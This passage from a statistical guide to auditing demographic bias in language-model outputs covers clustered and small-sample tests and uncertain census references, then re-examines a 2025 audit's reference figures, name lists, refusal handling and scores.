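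These corrections are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-robust errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Five prompts are therefore too few, even with 1,000 texts each, whichever correction the auditor applies.

In simulations of clustered data by Bowyer and colleagues, both ordinary and cluster-robust intervals were too narrow in small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian beta-binomial model contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. This model draws each prompt's rate from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how closely the prompts' rates gather around the overall rate, and ρ equals 1 ÷ (1 + d), so a ρ of 0.8 corresponds to a d of 0.25. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated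 data came from the same model it assumes. The method is still a good choice when there are few prompts, provided the auditor checks that the result does not depend heavily on the prior.

A mixed-effects logistic model also gives each prompt its own rate and can handle more complicated designs, such as several names under several wordings. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used one because it had 20 repeated answers for each medical case. NIST tried this kind of model on results from 22 language models and got narrower intervals than with simpler methods, but the approach requires extra assumptions about the data.

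An auditor who uses a mixed model has to convert its results into an overall share before comparing them with a census figure. The model's main coefficient describes a typical prompt, which can differ greatly from the average over all prompts. For example, if the prompts' log-odds of producing a woman average −3 with a standard deviation of 3, the typical prompt produces 5% women, but women make up about 19% of all the texts. Testing the 5% against a workforce share of 20% would wrongly suggest a large shortage of women.

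### When the reference is an estimate

Suppose the 500 profiles in the religion example were independent after all, but the 20% came from a survey that reached only 200 members of the group. Chance then affects both figures, and the auditor should compare them as two samples. With s as the observed proportion from n texts and p0 as the reference proportion from N respondents, the calculation is:

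z = (s − p0) ÷ √(s(1 − s)/n + p0(1 − p0)/N)

A two-sample test comparing 25% of 500 texts with 20% of 200 respondents gives a z of about 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.14. The one-sample test gave a z of 2.8 for the same texts because it treated the 20% as exact. If the texts are also clustered, with a design effect of 4.2, the two-sample z falls to about 1.0.

Even an unlimited number of generated texts would raise z to only about 1.8, because the survey's own error would remain. An auditor with a 200-person reference therefore cannot show that a 5-point gap is significant at the 5% level.

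*Neutrality Bites* treated its human baseline as a sample, using a chi-square test that allows for chance variation in both the human and model stories. The 5,950 animal stories written by models differed significantly from the human-written ones in the genders they gave the animals. The test treats every story as independent, but the model stories come from a few models and are about seven kinds of animal, so the result is most secure for those models and animals.

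#### When a census figure can count as fixed

An auditor can treat the reference as fixed when its error is small compared with the error in the observed proportion. If the two proportions are similar, allowing for the reference's error divides z by roughly √(1 + n/N), where n is the number of texts and N is the number of people behind the reference figure. With ten times as many people as texts, z shrinks by about 5%. A reference based on 5,000 respondents is therefore precise enough for most purposes when testing 500 texts, but not when testing 10,000.

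A full census has no sampling error, although it misses some people. An auditor can reasonably treat national racial shares as constants, as Shieh and colleagues do when they divide by them, but needs the standard error for shares that rest on few respondents, such as those within a small occupation. The American Community Survey's margins of error use 90% confidence, so dividing a margin by 1.645 gives the standard error.

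Survey weights usually increase the error. Pollsters give some respondents more weight to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the result depend more on those people. The effective number of respondents is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 of the 200 respondents have a weight of 1 and the other 100 have a weight of 3, the effective number is 400² ÷ 1,000, or 160. In the religion example, z then falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. A published margin of error often already allows for the weights, in which case correcting for them again would overstate the error.

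Bias in the reference is harder to handle than sampling error because it does not shrink as the survey grows. The Florida voter file that Shieh and colleagues used is so large that the sampling error for its White share would be about 0.01 percentage points, yet that share is 4.57 points above the national census figure. A two-sample test using the file's size would add almost no uncertainty for the reference and would leave the 4.57-point difference uncorrected. Differences in place, year, age range or question wording cause similar errors.

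### Reporting several plausible references

Sampling error formulas cannot account for uncertainty about which reference figure to use, so the auditor should show how the result changes under each plausible figure. Messing recommends doing the same for other fixed choices, such as the model and its temperature, and reports their effect beside the main estimate.

Suppose three surveys with different question wording estimate that 17%, 20% and 23% of the group have no religion. In the generated profiles, the share is 25%. The table gives the z-value for the difference between that share and each survey estimate. A z-value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

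| Reference | Texts independent, reference exact | Texts clustered, reference exact | Texts clustered, reference from 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 23% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The excess is significant in three of the nine cells, none of them in the last column. If an auditor published only the 2.8 figure, readers would not know this.

Some findings hold under every reasonable reference figure. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared generated stories about 106 occupations with American labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. The median share of men was below 20% in every model. A few points of error in either reference would not reverse this overall lean towards women, although the result for a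 single occupation could change.

The auditor can also report the reference figure below which the excess is significant. For 125 of 500 independent texts, the Wilson interval runs from 21.4% to 29.0%, so the excess is significant only if the true population share is below 21.4%. Correcting for clustering lowers this limit to 18.1%. Readers who trust a different survey can compare its figure with that limit.

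## A published audit checked step by step

The 2025 audit by Wang and colleagues covers the whole procedure, from choosing references to running binomial tests, and its tables are detailed enough to check most of the work. The audit has errors in its reference figures, labels and treatment of refusals, but several of its main findings still hold.

### The design and the headline results

The researchers tested four models that were current in August 2024 and have since been replaced: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+. Each description had to end with a list of the person's attributes. For four of these the model had to choose from fixed options:

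- politics: liberal, neutral or conservative
- religion: Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist or unaffiliated
- sexual orientation: heterosexual, homosexual or bisexual
- class: lower, middle or upper

The prompts covered 12 groups: men, women, four racial or ethnic groups, a comparison group with no particular race, and five generations from baby boomers to Generation Alpha (born from 2013). Each prompt either stated a group or gave only a name. For each gender, the researchers used 100 popular names five times each, which gave 500 texts. Every other group had 50 texts per model.

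The audit reports its results as two scores. The deviation score is the share of binomial tests against American survey figures with a p-value below 0.05. The stereotype score measures how much a model's answers differ between groups, without using the survey figures. It runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap). The table shows the range across the four models.

| Trait | Deviation, names | Deviation, stated groups | Stereotype, names | Stereotype, stated groups |
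|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.81–0.92 | 0.69–0.89 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.04–0.60 |
| Religion | 0.25–0.54 | 0.26–0.43 | 0.28–0.47 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.92 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.03–0.18 | 0.32–0.63 |
| Class | 0.58–0.94 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.06–0.57 |

When the prompt gave only a man's or woman's name, the models made 71% to 100% of the people liberal and 71% to 99% of them gay or bisexual. Most people were Christian or had no religion, though the mix varied widely. Claude gave no religion to 91% of the people with men's names and 53% of those with women's names. Middle class was the most common class. GPT-4o mini put nobody in the upper class in its 1,000 texts with men's and women's names, while Command R+ put 42% of the men and 32% of the women there.

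### Working back to the reference figures

The paper's tables do not list the reference proportions. They do give Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, from which a reader can recover them. With s as the observed proportion and p0 as the reference:

h = 2 × arcsin(√s) − 2 × arcsin(√p0)

For example, GPT-4o mini made none of the 50 people with Black names conservative, and the table gives an h of −0.35. When s is 0, the formula reduces to p0 = sin²(0.35 ÷ 2), or about 3%. A model with a true rate of 3% would produce no conservatives in 50 texts about 22% of the time, which is why this result has no star in the table.

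For politics, Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center's *Trends in party affiliation among demographic groups*, which reports 2017 surveys of registered voters. The table compares the recovered references with Pew's figures, in percent.

| Group | Reference used: conservative / neutral / liberal | Pew Research Center: Republican / independent / Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26 / 37 / 33 | 26 / 37 / 33 |
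| Men | 28 / 42 / 26 | 28 / 42 / 26 |
| Women | 28 / 42 / 26 | 25 / 32 / 39 |
| White | 33 / 37 / 26 | 33 / 37 / 26 |
| Black | 3 / 27 / 39 | 3 / 27 / 67 |
| Hispanic | 14 / 37 / 39 | 14 / 37 / 43 |
| Asian | 12 / 42 / 44 | 12 / 42 / 44 |

Four rows match exactly, which leaves little doubt about the source. But the study tests women against the men's figures. The reference figure for liberals among Black people is also 28 points too low, so that row adds up to only 69%.

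The error in the survey figure for Black people exaggerates one gap. Claude completed 48 texts with Black names and made 40 of the people (83%) liberal, which is 44 percentage points above the erroneous figure of 39%. The gap from the correct figure of 67% is 16 points, with a p-value of about 0.02. If Black voters who lean Democratic are also counted, the survey figure is 84% and the gap is less than one point.

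The same calculation reveals problems with other traits:

- Men and women also share one set of references for religion and sexual orientation. Command R+ made exactly 69.2% of both Christian, and neither result differed significantly from the shared reference of 67%. Surveys usually find that women are more religious than men, so separate references could change one of these verdicts.
- About 3% of men and 3% of women are gay, bisexual or transgender according to the references, but the figure for everyone is about 8%. These figures cannot all be right for one population. The 8% fits Gallup's 7.6%, which the paper cites, so the figures for men and women are probably too low.
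- The reference for Asian Americans is about 1% Buddhist and 6% Jewish. These two figures have probably been swapped, since the Jewish reference for White Americans is only 3%.
- For the religion of Generation Alpha, the paper cites a survey of 13-year-olds. They were born before 2013, so by the paper's own dates they belong to Generation Z.

### Party membership as a stand-in for ideology

The political reference would not fit the prompt even if every number had been copied correctly. The model had to label a person liberal, neutral or conservative, but the survey question was about party. According to Pew Research Center, it read, "do you consider yourself a Republican, Democrat, or independent?"

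Many Democrats are not liberals. In Pew Research Center's *Wide Gender Gap, Growing Educational Divide in Voters’ Party Identification* (2018), the full report on the same surveys, 46% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic called themselves liberal, 37% moderate and 15% conservative. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 68% called themselves conservative, 27% moderate and 4% liberal.

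An auditor can use these figures to estimate a reference share of conservatives among Black voters. About 84% of Black voters were on the Democratic side and 8% on the Republican side. If Black voters on each side were as likely to be conservative as all voters on that side, about 18% of Black voters were conservative (0.84 × 15% + 0.08 × 68%). The real figure may differ somewhat, but it is unlikely to be near 3%.

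If the true rate of conservatives is 18%, a sample of 50 would contain none about once in 20,000 audits. GPT-4o mini's lack of Black conservatives would then be a clear deviation. The study found no deviation because it used party as its reference, and few Black conservatives are Republicans.

The shortage of neutral people depends even more on definitions:

| Meaning of "neutral" | Share of all registered voters in 2017 |
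|---|---|
| Calls themselves independent | 37% |
| Calls themselves moderate (estimated as above) | about 30% |
| Neither belongs to nor leans towards a major party | 8% |

In a typical group of 50 people generated by GPT-4o mini, none were neutral. Compared with a baseline of 37%, this result has a p-value below 0.001, which the paper marks with three stars. Compared with 8%, the p-value is about 0.03. Claude and Command R+ produced two neutral people in several groups, a count that would not differ significantly from 8%.

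How a survey defines its population and categories matters more than its pollster or year. Pew Research Center found that 34% of registered voters were independents in 2018 and 2019, and Gallup found that 43% of all adults were in 2024. For a prompt that does not mention voting, a survey of all adults is the better source. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2025) has tracked party affiliation among all adults since 2020, but an auditor who prompts a model for liberals and conservatives still needs survey data on ideology.

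The political reference figures for age groups seem to come from a different source. The neutral reference for Millennials is about 36%, but Pew Research Center counted 44% of Millennial voters as independents. The paper also cites reports on Generation Z by the Public Religion Research Institute, another polling organisation, which may have supplied figures on ideology. If so, the political score combines tests against party membership with tests against political views.

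### "White" names and Jewish profiles

For the names labelled White, 72% to 82% of the people were described as Jewish, depending on the model, compared with a reference of 3%. Llama described 24% of them as rabbis. When the prompt called a person White instead, the three models that answered described nobody as Jewish.

The way the researchers chose the names probably explains the difference. They used an analysis of New York City baby names from 2011 to 2016 that gave each name an ethnic neutrality index:

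index = 1 − (White share² + Hispanic share² + Black share² + Asian share²)

The index is 0 for a name that only one group uses. A name whose bearers are 98% White and 2% Hispanic scores 0.04, while one whose bearers are 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 10% Black and 10% Asian scores 0.58. The researchers chose the names with the lowest scores.

This rule excludes most of the names White Americans have, because other groups use them too. In New York, which has a large Orthodox Jewish population, the names left over are likely to include many traditional Jewish ones. A name such as Moshe would score close to 0. Nightingale's *The Endless Stories in Baby Name Data* found that the names most distinctive of New York were ethnically Jewish, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Reading the list of names would settle the question.

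If the explanation is right, the models interpreted the names correctly and the label "White" is wrong. The result would then show that the models associate Jewish names with Judaism, and sometimes with being a rabbi. It would provide almost no evidence of how they portray White Americans.

The other name lists may have similar problems. The models made 40% to 50% of the people with Black names Muslim, but at most 2% of the people described as Black in the prompt. Names that only Black families in New York use may come disproportionately from Muslim immigrant communities. The models also made 18% to 30% of the people with Asian names Muslim, but none of the people described as Asian.

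A wrong label affects the comparison for every trait, including politics. Claude made 9 of the 47 people with "White" names (19%) conservative, significantly below the 33% of White voters who were Republicans. But according to Pew Research Center, Jewish voters favoured the Democratic side by 67% to 31%, while White voters as a whole favoured the Republican side by 51% to 43%. The low count of conservatives may therefore be about right for the people these names suggest.

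### Stars for texts that do not exist

Claude refused all 50 requests to describe a White person, so its row for White people shows 0% for every trait, and each zero has three stars. The other three models refused no requests.

There are no Claude texts to test, and the stars would be wrong even if Claude had written 50 profiles. The reference for White Hindus is about 1%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would produce none in 50 texts with probability 0.99^50, or 0.61. Since zero is the most likely result, it cannot be significant. GPT-4o mini's 50 profiles of White people also included no Hindus, and the table correctly gives that result no star.

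The row also has no effect sizes, and its confidence intervals all run from 0% to 0%. The researchers' software may have filled in a default value where it had nothing to calculate.

Claude's refusals followed an odd pattern in the other racial groups too:

| Stated group | Requests | Refusals | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 50 | Nobody |
| Black | 50 | 25, all for men | 25 women |
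| Asian | 50 | 24, all for women | 25 men and 1 woman |
| Hispanic | 50 | 2 | 48 people |

Claude's results for Black people are therefore about Black women, and its results for Asian people are almost entirely about Asian men. Any difference between the two rows could come from gender, race or both.

The printed percentages make such comparisons even harder because they include refusals in the denominator. In Claude's table, 50% of the Black people are liberal, with a confidence interval from 87% to 100%. The interval excludes the 50% estimate because it is based only on the 25 completed texts, all of which described a liberal. The significance tests apparently also use only the completed texts. Fifteen of the 25 women were Christian, and testing that against the reference of about 81% gives a p-value near 0.02, which matches the single star in the table, whereas testing 15 of 50 would have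 given three stars.

The paper's text then repeats the misleading percentages, stating that Claude portrayed 42% of Black people and 8% of Asian people as upper-class. Among completed texts, the shares are 84% (21 of 25) and 15% (4 of 26).

Claude described "a man" and "a woman" every time but never a White man or a White woman. An auditor could report this difference without any survey figures.

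### What the deviation score counts

The deviation score counts every significant result equally, whatever the size of the gap. Llama made 52.6% of the 500 people with men's names Christian, 14 points below the reference of 67%, a difference marked with three stars. When the prompt said only "a man", Llama made 54% of 50 people Christian. That gap is 13 points, but it just misses significance because the sample is a tenth the size. The score therefore counts only the first result as a deviation, although the two percentages are nearly the same.

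Small groups can also be absent without affecting the score. GPT-4o mini included no Jewish or Muslim people in the 600 texts with stated groups. None of the 24 tests flagged this, because samples of 50 are too small to detect the absence of groups this rare. At the reference proportions, the 600 texts would be expected to include about a dozen Jewish people, and fewer than one audit in 50,000 would include none.

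Religion has much lower deviation scores than politics partly because four of the six religions are similarly rare in most groups. The difference comes mostly from weaker tests for religion, so a reader who compares the scores might wrongly conclude that the models represent religion better than politics.

The researchers had no political or sexual orientation figures for Generation Alpha, but they also included those cells in the score's denominator, as tests that found no deviation. For names and sexual orientation, all 22 tests with reference figures were significant in every model. The published score is 0.917, or 22 out of 24. The paper's text gives it as 1, which is correct for the tests the researchers could run. The text also says that most stereotype scores for sexual orientation exceed 1, the highest possible value, but the highest in the table for names is 0.18.

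Claude's refusals shift the score in the other direction. Its political score for stated groups is 31 out of 36, or 0.86. Three of the 31 stars are for White people, whom Claude never described, and three of the 36 cells are for Generation Alpha and have no stars. Without these six cells, the score is 28 out of 30, or 0.93. For religion, removing the White row lowers Claude's score from 0.43 to 0.38.

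#### Overlapping tests and repeated names

Many of the tests repeat each other. When GPT-4o mini makes everyone in a group liberal, that one fact can count as three deviations. Sexual orientation has only two categories in the tests, so every result there counts twice.

The full study contains about 1,300 tests across the four models and two kinds of prompt, and the deviation score does not correct for the number of tests. Even if every model matched every reference, about 65 tests would be significant by chance. A correction would make little difference to results with three stars, but results with one star need much more caution.

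Repeated names weaken the one-star results further. Each racial group has only ten names, with five texts each. For Claude's 9 conservatives among 47 people with "White" names, z is about −2.0 if the texts are independent. If clustering doubled the variance, z would be −1.4, which is not significant. Llama's shortage of Christians among men's names is more reliable. Even if all five texts for each name agreed, leaving only 100 independent observations, z would still be about −3.

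### How one refused row changed the ranking

The stereotype score has three parts, for gender, race and age. In each part, the researchers find the two groups whose answers differ most and measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of percentages. The score is the average of these three gaps.

For politics and stated groups, Claude has the highest score of the four models, at 0.60. Recalculating it from the percentages in the tables gives the following:

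| Part | Largest gap as published | Largest gap among completed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 1 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The published average is possible only if the racial gap is 1, the maximum. Almost everyone Claude described in the racial groups was liberal, so the completed texts can't produce a gap close to that. The gap must come from the empty White row, so the score evidently treats a group with no answers as completely different from every other group. Claude's scores for religion and class also require a racial gap of 1.

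Without the empty row, Claude falls from first to third, behind Command R+ (0.42) and Llama (0.35). The published ranking therefore reflects Claude's refusals more than the politics of the people it described. Differences in refusals are worth reporting as a separate result.

The score uses only the largest gaps, so a single group can determine most of it. Llama made all 50 people described as baby boomers conservative and nearly everyone else liberal. The baby boomers account for almost all of Llama's score of 0.35.

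### The findings that survive

The excess of liberals among people with men's and women's names is far too large for any of these problems to explain. The lowest share, 71% for men's names in Command R+, is well above the 26% of male voters who were Democrats and even the 44% who were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Using ideology as the reference would widen the gap, since only about a quarter of all voters called themselves liberal.

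The paper overstates its findings when it says that all four models overrepresent liberals for every type of prompt. Command R+ made 70% of the people described only as "a man" conservative. Claude made 90% of the people explicitly described as baby boomers conservative, but only 26% of those with typical baby boomer names. Apparently the words "baby boomer" evoke a stereotype that the names do not.

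Gay and bisexual people are also still overrepresented for names, whether the reference is 3% or 8%. So are Buddhists among people whom the prompt called Asian. They made up 62% to 98% of that group in the three models that answered every request, and correcting the apparent swap would raise the reference only from 1% to about 6%.

These findings still depend on a prompt that required a political affiliation and a sexual orientation for everyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing the options may lead a model to choose answers it would not otherwise have given. The order of the options cannot be the whole explanation. "Liberal" was the first political option, but "heterosexual" also came first in its list, and the models rarely chose it for people with men's or women's names. Removing the attribute list from the prompt would show how often the models mention these traits when not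 asked for them.

The result for GPT-4o mini and men's names appears in the paper as 99.8% liberal with three stars. A fuller report would give the counts, the prompt and several references, and would not need a p-value for a gap this large:

GPT-4o mini wrote five descriptions for each of 100 popular American men's names, at a temperature of 0.7. It was prompted to give each person a political affiliation, with liberal, neutral and conservative as the options. It refused no requests and described 499 of the 500 people as liberal (99.8%), one as conservative and none as neutral. Counting each name as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 100%. In surveys of registered voters from 2017, Pew Research Center found that 26% of men were Democrats and 44% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. A rough estimate from the same surveys is that 22% of men were liberal. The model's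 share is 56 to 78 percentage points above these figures. The result applies to this prompt and this version of the model.
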